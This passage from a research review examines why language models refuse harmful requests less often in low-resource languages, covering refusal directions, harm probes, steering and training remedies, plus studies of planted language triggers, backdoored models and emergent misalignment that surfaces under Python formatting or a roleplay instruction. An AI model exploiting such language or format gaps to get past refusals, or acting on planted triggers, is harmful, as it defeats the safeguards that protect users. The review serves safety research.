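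A model's training text on a subject may also differ between languages. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers further trained a model on 64,000 examples of text scripted by the Chinese state. The original model had called China an autocracy, but the retrained one called it democratic. A model could therefore answer differently in Chinese and English because it learned different claims from the texts in each language, even if its refusal rule is the same in both. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on the same claims in both languages, then comparing their refusals.

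#### Poor understanding

The most direct way to check whether a model misunderstood a request it refused is to ask it, in the same language, what kind of request it was. Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese models, in Chinese, whether each request would help people organise collective action. The models could distinguish organising from mere criticism, yet they refused some requests that contained only criticism. Failure to understand that distinction therefore does not explain these refusals.

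Nobody has reported the same check for LSR. It would mean asking Gemini in Igala whether each request is harmful, then comparing refusals only for the requests it classifies correctly in both languages. Native speakers would also need to write harmless requests on similar subjects, because otherwise a model that labels everything harmful would pass.

A correct classification shows only that the model has not completely misunderstood the request. The model with weakened meaning in the earlier example could pass this test because it scores harmful Swahili requests higher than harmless ones, but not high enough to refuse them. Researchers have to measure the harm score in the hidden states to find out whether it is lower in Swahili.

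## Internal measurements: harm recognition and refusal across languages

When a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Swahili, it may have failed to detect the harm in the Swahili version, or detected it and answered anyway. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by examining the hidden states of open models in about forty languages, but they disagree about the results.

### Refusal directions in 14 languages

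For *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) created a dataset called PolyRefuse by translating harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages with Google Translate. To compute a refusal direction, they subtracted the model's average state for harmless requests from its average state for harmful ones, at the tokens between the request and the answer. They used only harmful requests that the model was inclined to refuse, and kept the vector with the strongest effect on refusal.

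The refusal directions from different languages were roughly parallel. Adding the English, German or Thai direction to the hidden states made the models answer almost no harmful requests in most languages. Removing one of these directions made the models refuse less in every language, so refusal seems to depend on much the same direction across languages.

Wang and colleagues limit this claim to "safety-aligned" languages, in which the model already refuses reliably. Yoruba was the exception. Gemma 2 9B answered 58 percent of harmful Yoruba requests, and adding the English direction lowered that only to 28 percent.

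If the direction is shared, why do models refuse less in other languages? Wang and colleagues blame poor separation between harmful and harmless requests, which they measured with the silhouette score:

| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

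English has the highest silhouette score in every model, but the scores for other languages do not match how often the models refuse. Llama answered only 3.5 percent of harmful requests in German, where its score is 0.22, and 82.9 percent in Yoruba, where its score is 0.32. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba requests form a tight cluster, which raises the score even though the cluster lies close to the harmless one. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the score a poor guide to whether a model will refuse. They also note that they measured states at the layer where refusal is triggered, and the model may identify harm earlier.

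### Readable harm, missing refusals

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested the same three models. They classed languages as high-resource if they made up more than 1 percent of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and as low-resource if they made up less than 0.1 percent. The six low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in high-resource languages but 43.9 percent in low-resource ones. Qwen refused only 4.4 percent of harmful requests in Amharic.

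The researchers computed a harmfulness direction by pooling requests in the ten high-resource languages and subtracting the average hidden state of the harmless requests from that of the harmful ones, at the last token of the prompt. Wang and colleagues computed their refusal direction in nearly the same way, so the different names don't imply different kinds of direction. A request's harm score is the position of its hidden state along the harmfulness direction. The score also separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance even in the worst cases. Some languages with high AUCs had very low refusal rates.

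Aziz and colleagues conclude that a complete lack of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures. Their evidence supports this conclusion, but not the stronger claim in their title. An AUC of 0.85 is compatible with a large weakening of meaning. In the earlier threshold example, the model with weakened Swahili meaning would have an AUC of about 0.86 in Swahili and 0.99 in English.

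Adding the harmfulness direction to the states at increasing strengths raised refusal of harmful requests in every group of languages, but low-resource languages needed a larger addition to reach their peak refusal rate. This shows that the refusal mechanism still works in those languages, but not that the model recognised the harm, because a large enough addition could make a model refuse harmless requests too.

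### What happens to harmless requests

In all three models, harmful requests had lower harm scores in low-resource languages. This could be an additive shift or weakened meaning, and the scores of harmless requests would distinguish the two. Aziz and colleagues plot those scores but report the change only for harmful requests.

Their refusal rates provide an indirect test. If every score had simply moved down, the models would refuse harmless requests less often as well. They refused them more often. The last two columns of this table apply the earlier signal detection formulas to the average rates, to give discriminability (d′) and reluctance to refuse (c):

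| Languages | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 87.9% | 1.1% | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Medium-resource | 78.9% | 1.7% | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Low-resource | 43.9% | 9.8% | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Reluctance (c) barely changes, while d′ falls by two thirds. It also falls in each model, from 3.4 to 0.5 in Qwen, from 3.5 to 1.1 in Llama and from 3.7 to 1.8 in Gemma. An additive shift alone would have raised c and left d′ unchanged.

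Errors in judging the answers could account for part of the fall. GPT-4o-mini labelled which answers were refusals, and Aziz and colleagues had people check 600 of its labels for low-resource languages. Of the 473 answers that people judged not to be refusals, it had labelled 32 (7 percent) as refusals. Correcting for these errors and for the refusals it missed would lower the refusal rate for harmless requests from 9.8 to about 4 percent and raise d′ to about 1.7, still only half its value in high-resource languages. Some of the remaining refusals may have occurred because the model did not understand the request.

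The measured refusal rate depends heavily on the choice of judge. Aziz and colleagues reported that Gemma refused 67 percent of PolyRefuse's 572 harmful test requests in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues, who translated the answers into English and used a different judging program, reported 43 percent.

The averages also hide differences between languages. Llama refused 0.8 percent of harmless requests in Swahili, about as few as in English. Its d′ fell from 4.1 in English to 2.1 in Swahili, and its c rose from 0.6 to 1.3, which looks like a mixture of both faults. Because d′ describes a model's decisions rather than its hidden states, a model could represent harm well and still have a low d′ if something else, such as confusion about the language, also affects whether it refuses.

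### A classifier calibrated with 32 examples per class

To find out whether the information in the hidden states could support better decisions, Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier that controls refusal. It works in four steps:

1. Compute a harmfulness direction for each high-resource language and find the ten axes that best capture these directions.
2. Train a classifier on positions along the ten axes, using examples in the high-resource languages together with 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language.
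3. Use the same examples to choose the score above which a request counts as harmful.
4. While the model generates its answer, add the harmfulness direction if the request counts as harmful, and do the opposite if it counts as harmless.

The strength of the addition comes from the high-resource scores, so nobody has to tune it for each language. This table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of harmful and harmless requests that each model refused in the six low-resource languages:

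| Model | Unmodified | High-resource examples only | With 32 target-language examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

With the target-language examples, the models refused 67.2 percent of harmful requests and 12.7 percent of harmless ones, an average difference of 54.5 points. The best competing method, trained on the same examples, reached a difference of 33.6 points. Accuracy on a multilingual version of the MMLU exam hardly changed.

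This result is better evidence for a failure to act than the result of adding the direction to every request. The classifier uses only the hidden states, yet with its help the models distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones more reliably than they had alone. So the states contained information that the models had not used. Some of the gain may come from refitting the classifier with target-language examples rather than from moving its threshold.

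The classifier works much better for Gemma than for Llama. With it, Gemma refused 96.7 percent of harmful requests and 3.6 percent of harmless ones in Swahili, close to its unmodified rates in English. For Llama in the low-resource languages, the ten-axis classifier had an F1 score of 0.72, averaged over calibration sets of zero to 64 examples per class. A classifier that called every request harmful would have scored 0.70 on the same test set.

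The remaining failures also had different causes. In Gemma, 94 percent were harmful requests that the classifier had labelled harmless. In Qwen, 68 percent were requests that the classifier had correctly labelled harmful but the model still answered after the addition. The most extreme results were Qwen's in Amharic. The classifier recognised 84 percent of the harmful requests, yet the model still answered more than half of all the harmful requests, which a new threshold cannot fix.

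Machine-translated requests may differ from what people write, so Aziz and colleagues also tested the intervention on IndoSafety, a benchmark that native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. The intervention raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 6 to 68 percent in Qwen, 15 to 89 percent in Gemma and 16 to 60 percent in Llama. But the benchmark contains no harmless requests, and adding the direction to every request produced slightly more refusals than the intervention did.

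### Harmless requests that look harmful

The harmless requests in PolyRefuse are ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and have little in common with the harmful ones, so a classifier can separate the two sets by topic or vocabulary without representing harm. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026), a direct reply to Aziz and colleagues, reports that request length alone separated a similar pair of datasets with an AUC of 0.69.

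They trained linear probes on English requests and tested them on translations into nine languages. In one condition, the harmless requests were Alpaca instructions. In the other, the requests came from XSTest, a benchmark in which harmless requests resemble harmful ones, as in a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). These are some of the AUCs for Qwen 2.5 7B:

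| Language | Unrelated harmless requests | Similar harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

Aya Expanse 8B, a model trained for many languages, gave almost the same pattern. In Amharic, the probe could hardly tell a harmful request from a harmless one that resembled it. (The paper at one point describes the 200 harmful XSTest requests as safe ones, apparently by mistake, since XSTest contrasts 250 safe requests with 200 unsafe ones.)

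Poor translation could produce the same result. Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and compared them with the originals. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations scored about equally well, yet the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. However, the score counts matching strings of characters. A translator that rendered "kill" with a verb used only for living things would change the meaning of the Python question and barely affect the score.

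The number of tokens per word may also matter. Qwen's tokeniser uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word. Once Balani and Panda controlled for tokens per word and translation quality, the amount of training data no longer significantly predicted the fall in AUC. With only nine languages, they could not separate the effects of tokenisation and training data. Tokenisation alone is unlikely to explain the fall, because Hindi needed slightly more tokens than Amharic in Qwen but its AUC fell far less.

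A probe trained on English can also fail on another language because the model represents harm along a different axis in that language. Detecting this requires a probe trained in that language. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) trained such probes for 18 languages in three models. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of similar structure and length, such as a letter inciting violence with a letter encouraging peace. The AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward in all but the five languages with the least data. In two of those, Yoruba and Zulu, it approached chance in the late layers.

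Probes can therefore often detect harm even when the harmless requests have the same structure and length. But these probes had an easier task than the one in XSTest, because the substituted words differ in obvious ways and a probe trained in Turkish can learn the Turkish words. For low-resource languages, Ifebi and colleagues mostly found what they call mixed failure, in which the states contain some information about harm but do not lie far enough along the refusal direction. They computed that direction by taking the average state for English requests the model refused and subtracting the average for those it answered.

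### Sarvam-30B

Kompella and Mahajan also used a harder comparison, translating 100 harmful requests and a harmless counterpart of each from English into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. For each language and each layer of Sarvam-30B, they subtracted the average state for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones.

At layer 11, the resulting harm directions were closely aligned, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. Their language probe was also least accurate at this layer. They conclude that the model detects harm in all six languages and that the failure comes later.

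Kompella and Mahajan's figures show that the internal signal for harm is also weaker in the Indian languages. At layer 11, the harm vector had a length of 37.4 in English and between 22 and 25 in the other languages, so the average distance between harmful and harmless requests was 59 to 67 percent of the distance in English. A probe for harm was also about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. Kompella and Mahajan call this a head start for English, but the same gap would appear if meaning were weakened in the Indian languages. Whether the gap is large enough to cause the missing refusals depends on how much the scores vary between requests.

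#### Restoring refusal

Kompella and Mahajan computed a separate refusal direction by subtracting the model's average state when it complied from its average state when it refused. This direction was almost perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10, and the difference between the two averages grew steadily towards the end of the network. The model thus seems to detect harm and produce refusals along different directions.

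The harm direction still influences refusal. Adding it at layer 10 in a single pass raised the probability of refusal, but the rise disappeared before the last layer. Adding it for every generated token made the model refuse 65 percent of the harmful requests that it had previously answered, but only 4 percent of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13 percent of the harmful requests.

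The 4 percent rate for harmless requests matters more than the 65 percent rate for harmful ones. Every request received the same addition, so the difference must come from the model, which already distinguished many of the harmful requests from their harmless counterparts. This is some of the strongest evidence that a model can detect harm and fail to act on it. However, the samples were small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the harmful requests is 50 to 78 percent.

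Attention in layer 18 suppressed refusal, and halving its output also restored refusal, in 54 percent of cases, without editing the harm direction. With this change, the model refused one harmless request in 35, and its perplexity on ordinary English text rose by 9 percent.

#### Language-specific experts

In each of its 19 layers except the first, Sarvam-30B has 128 specialised subnetworks, called experts, and uses six of them for each token. For every language and layer, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with harm. The Jaccard overlap between the English list and those for the Indian languages was 0.43 at layer 11 and 0.03 at layer 18. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that the model recognises harm in a way shared across languages, then processes it through different experts in each language, so refusal can fail in one language but not in others.

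They call this "a candidate mechanism", and they are right to be cautious, because the lists come from correlations and nobody changed the experts to see what happened to refusal. Late layers also prepare words in a particular language, so they would probably use different experts for Hindi and English even in a model that refused equally well in both. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a second model with experts, showed the same fall in overlap. It also answered more harmful requests in the Indian languages (28 percent) than in English (7 percent), so this result does not show whether the fall in overlap causes the gap or only occurs alongside it.

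The low overlap at layer 18 could also be due to chance. Two random lists of ten experts out of 128 have an average overlap of 0.04, so mostly noisy lists would give the same result. One test would be to split the English requests into two halves and compare their lists. If the halves also have little in common at layer 18, the low overlap between languages is not evidence of a difference between them. In addition, one of the components that contributed most to refusal in layer 18 was a shared expert, which processes every token in every language.

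A direct test would be to route Hindi requests through the late-layer experts that English requests use, and compare the result with routing them through randomly chosen experts. If only the English experts restored refusal, that would show that language-specific processing is a cause of the lost refusals.

### Bashkir, Tajik and four African languages

Sarvam-30B's developers built it for the languages in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated Wang and colleagues' experiments on Qwen 2.5 14B in three languages with much less support: Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian, written in Cyrillic).

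| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful requests refused | Refused after adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.36 | 95% | – |
| Belarusian | 0.17 | 75% | 99% |
| Tajik | 0.07 | 8% | 57% |
| Bashkir | 0.05 | 12% | 59% |

In Ivanova's study, unlike in the one by Wang and colleagues, poor separation occurs together with missing refusals. At the layer she measured, only the Belarusian refusal direction was close to the English one. In Tajik and Bashkir, the model still answered more than 40 percent of harmful requests after the English direction was added. She concludes that universality is a matter of degree and depends on how well the model already refuses in a language.

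The partial recovery does not show why the model still did not refuse the remaining requests. Aziz and colleagues found that low-resource languages need a larger addition of the direction, so adding more of it might have restored more refusals in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova did not add the direction to harmless requests, so the 59 percent refusal rate in Bashkir could reflect a model that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, as in Sarvam-30B, or one that now refuses more than half of all requests, including harmless ones.

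Ivanova's layer-by-layer comparison gives some reason to doubt that the refusal signal is missing. She measured the silhouette scores at layer 30, which was best for English. The Bashkir direction came closest to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25, so harmful and harmless requests in these languages may be better separated at other layers. She also concludes that directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik requests do not reliably affect refusal, though in her results the Tajik direction had a sizeable effect in Belarusian.

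The study covers one model, and the translations are a weak point. Ivanova checked them using Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about Bashkir. If Google's translation garbled a request, the model might answer it because the harm was no longer clear.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reduced this problem by having native speakers correct the translations into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured how much of the English harm difference remained in each language. If r is the average state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, then

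retained share = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

At layer 16, the retained share was below 10 percent, and sometimes negative, in every combination of language and model except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27 percent. For comparison, the lengths and cosine similarities in Sarvam-30B imply a retained share of 53 to 60 percent for the Indian languages.

A low share means that harm does not move the state along the English direction. Harm could still be readable along another direction, so the models may still represent it. For Swahili in Qwen 2.5, the share was about −1 percent, which would give harmful and harmless requests nearly the same average score on the English direction. This is hard to reconcile with Balani and Panda's English probe, which separated them with an AUC of 0.99 when the harmless requests were unrelated instructions and 0.79 when they were similar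 to the harmful ones. The choice of requests is a likely reason for the discrepancy, because subtracting two averages captures every difference between the two sets, including topic and style.

### Weak representation or failure to act?

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Aziz and colleagues accept that separation is weak in some languages and that these languages may need new training. Balani and Panda accept that a weak signal can be enough to restore refusals once the threshold is adjusted. They disagree about whether the representation of harm survives translation intact. Evidence from similar harmless requests suggests that it does not for Swahili, Telugu and Amharic, at least in the two models tested.

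But a degraded representation does not explain every failure. Most of PolyRefuse's harmful requests are flagrant, and a model does not need fine distinctions to refuse them. Qwen refused only 23 percent of them in Swahili, even though a probe trained on English separated similar Swahili requests from ordinary instructions almost perfectly. The information needed to refuse those requests was present, even if it was only a crude signal that the topic was dangerous. Fine distinctions matter when someone tries to fix the problem, because a model that refused every Swahili request with a high score on such a crude measure would also refuse the question about the Python process.

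Which explanation fits better depends on both the language and the model. For Gemma in Swahili, harm is readable from the internal representation, and a small correction nearly restores English performance. For Yoruba and Zulu, several measurements suggest that the representation itself fails and that a better threshold would not be enough. Training that changes the representation, for example at a middle layer, would be a better remedy. Qwen in Amharic seems to have both problems, since its harm representation fails on similar requests and the model often does not act on harm that a classifier can detect.

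None of these experiments shows that the *language* of a request suppresses refusal. A language penalty or weakened meaning could have lowered the score, and adding the harmfulness direction raises it in either case. The patching test proposed earlier could distinguish these explanations because it changes only the language component of a harmful Swahili request.

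## Training experiments that create or reduce dependence on surface form

Outside researchers seldom know which languages a developer used to teach a model to refuse. If the model answers a harmful request in Swahili, its training may have contained no Swahili refusals, or many that had little effect. Researchers who train a model know which forms its training data included and can test it on others. They can also deliberately make a behaviour depend on form to study that dependence.

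### Behaviour that appears only after a cue

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) studies versions of Qwen3-14B that acquired hidden behaviours through fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples. One version answers English prompts in English, but switches to French when a special marker comes before the prompt. Another adds French phrases to its English reply when the prompt contains some French. Asked to "Describe the sky in three words, s'il vous plaît", it gives three English adjectives followed by "C'est magnifique!" The French in the prompt only means "please", so its language rather than its meaning triggers the extra French.

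To measure how far the first version depends on its marker, Kutsyk and Zieliński used a program that scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how confident it is that the text is French. If s is the average score, then

cue dependence = s(with marker) − s(without marker)

The value rose from 0.00 after 10 training steps to 0.26 after 100 and 0.96 after 160. The subtraction is necessary because a model that always answered in French would score 1 with the marker even if the marker had no effect.

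*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) sets a general requirement that a model's artificial behaviour be common on prompts that contain the trigger and rare on matched prompts that do not. One could test refusal the same way, with Swahili in place of the trigger, by subtracting the share of harmful requests a model answers when they are in English from the share it answers when they are in Swahili. But adding a trigger leaves the wording of the request unchanged, whereas translating the request can also make the model understand it less well. This test therefore could not show whether the model refused less because of the language itself or because it understood less of the request.

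Deliberately trained dependence on surface form may also differ from dependence that arises by accident. Wang, Bau and Wallace examined 80 models that another team had fine-tuned to follow hidden rules, and found that their scores for ordinary conversation averaged 86 percent of the original model's. When they retrained these models with a gentler method, the logit lens became better at revealing the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. Findings from models damaged by fine-tuning may therefore not hold for undamaged ones.

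A model can also learn to treat the language of a request as a trigger for harmful behaviour. *BadLingual* (2025) describes a model that an attacker deliberately altered to give biased answers to questions in German. Because the attacker created this dependence, the example doesn't show how often ordinary training produces it.

A tester can try every language a model knows, but a secret marker could be almost anything. Kutsyk and Zieliński therefore trained an add-on that makes a model describe its own hidden behaviour. For the French-switching model, at most 8 percent of their questions produced a correct description when cue dependence was 0.26 or lower, compared with more than half once it reached 0.70. An earlier add-on, trained on many other models, never described this behaviour correctly and nearly always named a wrong one.

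### A signal that language probes miss

The developers of Gaperon-8B planted a harmless trigger during its original training, so that three Latin words at the end of an English text make the model continue in French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) report in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* that the trigger works 98.9 percent of the time. It works 70 percent of the time when the three words are reversed, and at least 96 percent of the time when they are rearranged in any of the four other orders.

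The researchers used activation patching to trace how the three-word trigger makes the model switch to French. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about the three words into the state of the last token. When the researchers replaced that state at any later layer with one from a run in which noise hid the trigger, the model no longer switched to French. Most of the conversion of this signal into French words happens in the last of the 32 layers.

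Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary French and English sentences, and these identified French text at every layer. When applied to the triggered text, the probes classified it as English through most of the middle and late layers, even though the model's state already contained what it needed to produce French.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal (perpendicular) to the model's natural language direction. They concede that this direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, so those layers have no stable axis against which to measure the angle. The patching results do not depend on the signal being orthogonal.

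A simpler explanation is that the probes may mainly detect the language of the input text, not the intended output language. The two were always the same in the sentences used to train the probes. The triggered text contains English and Latin but no French, so such a probe would correctly classify it as English even though the intended output is French. Training another probe on English prompts that call for a French answer, such as translation prompts, would show whether the trigger uses the model's ordinary signal for "answer in French". There is some reason to expect that it does, because the last layer treats the trigger's signal and that of natural French alike.

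### Misaligned answers that depend on format

Training can also create dependence on surface form unintentionally. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then also gave dangerous advice and endorsed extreme views in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*. When they altered the test prompts to resemble the coding tasks, the share of misaligned answers rose from 20 to 65 percent (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*).

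Dubiński and colleagues then mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, a common way to prevent the problem. They asked each model the same eight questions with and without an instruction to fill in a template and answer as a Python string. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the mixture, the results were:

| Model | Misaligned answers, plain question | Misaligned answers, Python format |
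|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |

Results on the plain questions stayed below these limits even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the mixture, so a tester who used only them would have concluded that the mixing had worked.

Training on helpful conversations *after* the insecure code was more effective. After 10,000 such examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, and 0.41 percent of its answers in the Python format were misaligned. The Python rate is still about ten times the plain rate, but it is far below 22.3 percent, so the later training also removed nearly all of the dependence on format.

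The format instruction changes meaning as well as form, because it also mentions code. Topics can act as cues too. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, and never to someone bored on a road trip. Here the model is responding to meaning, though in a strange way.

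Another of their experiments separates wording from meaning more clearly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that teaches it to adopt Hitler's persona, always with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When asked their name without an instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, but with the original instruction they did so almost every time. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers, though the rates varied widely between training runs. Since this instruction means the opposite of the original, the models must have been reacting largely to the words the two share.

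### The same content in another format

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, changed the format of the training data instead of the test. They rewrote bad medical advice as small computer functions that return the same advice, and insecure code as advice about programming. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5 percent.

Format also affected what the models learned internally. Li and colleagues computed a misalignment direction for each fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B from differences between average hidden states. The directions from bad medical advice and from a dataset of odd aesthetic preferences, both in a chat format, had a cosine similarity of 0.80 despite their different content. The similarity was only 0.46 between the directions from the medical advice and from the same advice rewritten as code.

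Their explanation is that misalignment spreads to prompts that the original model already represents as similar to the training data. To test this, they measured how far 822 prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's hidden states before fine-tuning. The further away a prompt was, the less misaligned the answer was after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer, so the correlation for single prompts would be weaker.

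Similarity to the test questions probably does not explain the whole effect of format. If it did, rewriting insecure code as advice should increase misalignment, because advice is closer to the ordinary conversation used in the test questions. Yet Li and colleagues report that misalignment dropped for all their datasets, apparently including this one. The rewriting may have changed more than the format. In one of their examples, the original code contains a weak security check with no comment on the weakness, while the advice version explicitly describes the weakness as fine.

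Answer length is another possible cause. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that both the misalignment and its reversal are very sensitive to superficial features of the data. The rapid return to good behaviour reported in earlier work largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. A short function and a paragraph of advice differ in length as well as format, so an experiment that compares them should control for length.

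These studies use "format" in a wider sense than language, script or encoding, and they did not translate the test questions. Their results make it plausible that refusals learned in English stay partly tied to English, but that needs a direct test.

### LASA: training refusal on shared meaning

Yang, Liu and colleagues (April 2026) ran such a test in *LASA* and proposed a three-stage remedy, Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment. They believe that models learn to understand many languages through shared internal states but learn to refuse from text in only a few, so refusal spreads across languages less well than understanding does.

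1. **Find the semantic bottleneck.** The researchers run the same queries in several languages through the model and compute silhouette scores by query and by language at each layer. They choose the layer

   L = argmax over l of [S_query(l) − S_language(l)]

   where the query score exceeds the language score by the most.

2. **Train a classifier at that layer.** A small neural network learns to label the hidden state of a request as harmful or harmless. The language model's own parameters stay fixed during this stage.

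3. **Train the model to use the classifier's output.** If the classifier labels a request harmful, the system inserts a short notice before the answer, saying that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse in the user's language. If not, the model answers as usual. Further training teaches it to respond appropriately in both cases.

In the earlier example with the egg and train questions, the difference between the two silhouette scores was −0.99 when the languages were far apart and 1.35 when they were close together, so the formula would select the second arrangement. In real models, the score by language was high in the early layers, low in the middle and high again at the end, while the score by query followed the opposite pattern. Across all seven models, the selected layer was between 44 percent (layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B) and 68 percent (layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B)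 of the way through the network.

The probes in *CLaS-Bench* could still identify the language from layer 14 of the same Llama model, so "language-agnostic" is too strong a description of these layers. A classifier at the bottleneck could therefore use language information too, though language differences there are small compared with differences in content.

#### Results in languages left out of training

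Yang and colleagues compared LASA with six ordinary training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate good answers, and the other five, including DPO, train it on judgments of better and worse answers. Every method used safety data in English, Chinese and Korean only. The researchers then tested the models in ten languages on MultiJail and a translated version of HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from Qwen2.5-7B in two languages that were not in the safety data.

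| Method | MultiJail, Swahili | MultiJail, Bengali | HarmBench, Swahili | HarmBench, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56 | 27 | 86 | 52 |
| SFT | 51 | 13 | 67 | 16 |
| DPO | 47 | 15 | 70 | 33 |
| KTO | 57 | 11 | 73 | 28 |
| ORPO | 45 | 12 | 56 | 14 |
| CPO | 44 | 19 | 79 | 38 |
| MPO | 46 | 16 | 72 | 32 |
| LASA | 13 | 5 | 25 | 16 |

On MultiJail, the ordinary methods reduced unsafe answers to 2 percent or less in English but left between 44 and 57 percent of the Swahili answers unsafe. LASA reduced the Swahili figure to 13 percent. Averaged over all ten languages and both benchmarks, unsafe answers fell from 18.8 to 4.1 percent in Qwen and from 24.7 to 2.8 percent in Llama.

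The Swahili figures are also the least certain. GPT-4o judged which answers were unsafe, and it agreed with people on 96.5 percent of a sample overall but only 80 percent in Swahili. Errors of that size could shift the figures considerably, but they are unlikely to explain a fall from at least 44 percent to 13 percent.

### Incomplete generalisation or poor Swahili?

Refusal training generalised to some languages and scripts that were absent from its training data. On HarmBench, the ordinary methods reduced Llama's rate of unsafe answers in Thai from 27 percent to between 1 and 8 percent, without any Thai training data. They also helped considerably in Bengali, whose script is unlike that of any training language. They failed most in Swahili, even though it uses the same alphabet as English.

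A more likely reason is that the models understand Swahili less well. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and found that the classifier recognised harmful Swahili requests more accurately in models that did better on a Swahili version of the MMLU exam. They fitted the curve

accuracy = c (1 − a e^(−b × MMLU))

which rises steeply at first and then levels off. The fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.988), though a curve with three adjustable constants can easily fit a handful of models. Larger models also differ in more than their Swahili. Still, the pattern is what weakened meaning would produce.

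Poor comprehension cannot be the whole explanation either. LASA's classifier had no Swahili training data and takes only Qwen's hidden state as input, yet it identified most of the harmful Swahili requests. The middle of the network therefore already contained the information needed to recognize many of the harmful requests that Qwen answered after ordinary training. Aziz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by repairing refusals without retraining.

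Ordinary training generalised incompletely, but mostly where comprehension was weak. Incomplete generalisation and weak comprehension may reinforce each other, because a weakened harm score can fall below a threshold set in English. A classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests more sharply would still catch the request. A cleaner test of dependence on form would exclude one language from the safety training, chosen because the model speaks it as well as English. The results for Thai suggest that the remaining gap would be small, at least for blatantly harmful requests.

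Training on more languages might also help, whichever they are. *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) describes training that makes the middle-layer states of translated sentences more similar. Matching sentences across 20 languages worked better after training on five languages paired with English than after training on one, and which one made little difference. The study did not measure refusal.

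### The layer or the added classifier?

LASA differs from its competitors in more than the layer it uses. It adds a classifier and a notice that tells the model in plain words to refuse. Yang and colleagues' results allow a closer comparison than their main table, because they also combined the classifier with SFT and ORPO in place of KTO, which LASA normally uses. These are the percentages of unsafe Swahili answers with the same training method, averaged over the two benchmarks:

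| Model | Training method | Without classifier | With classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 59.0 | 15.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KTO | 65.0 | 19.0 |
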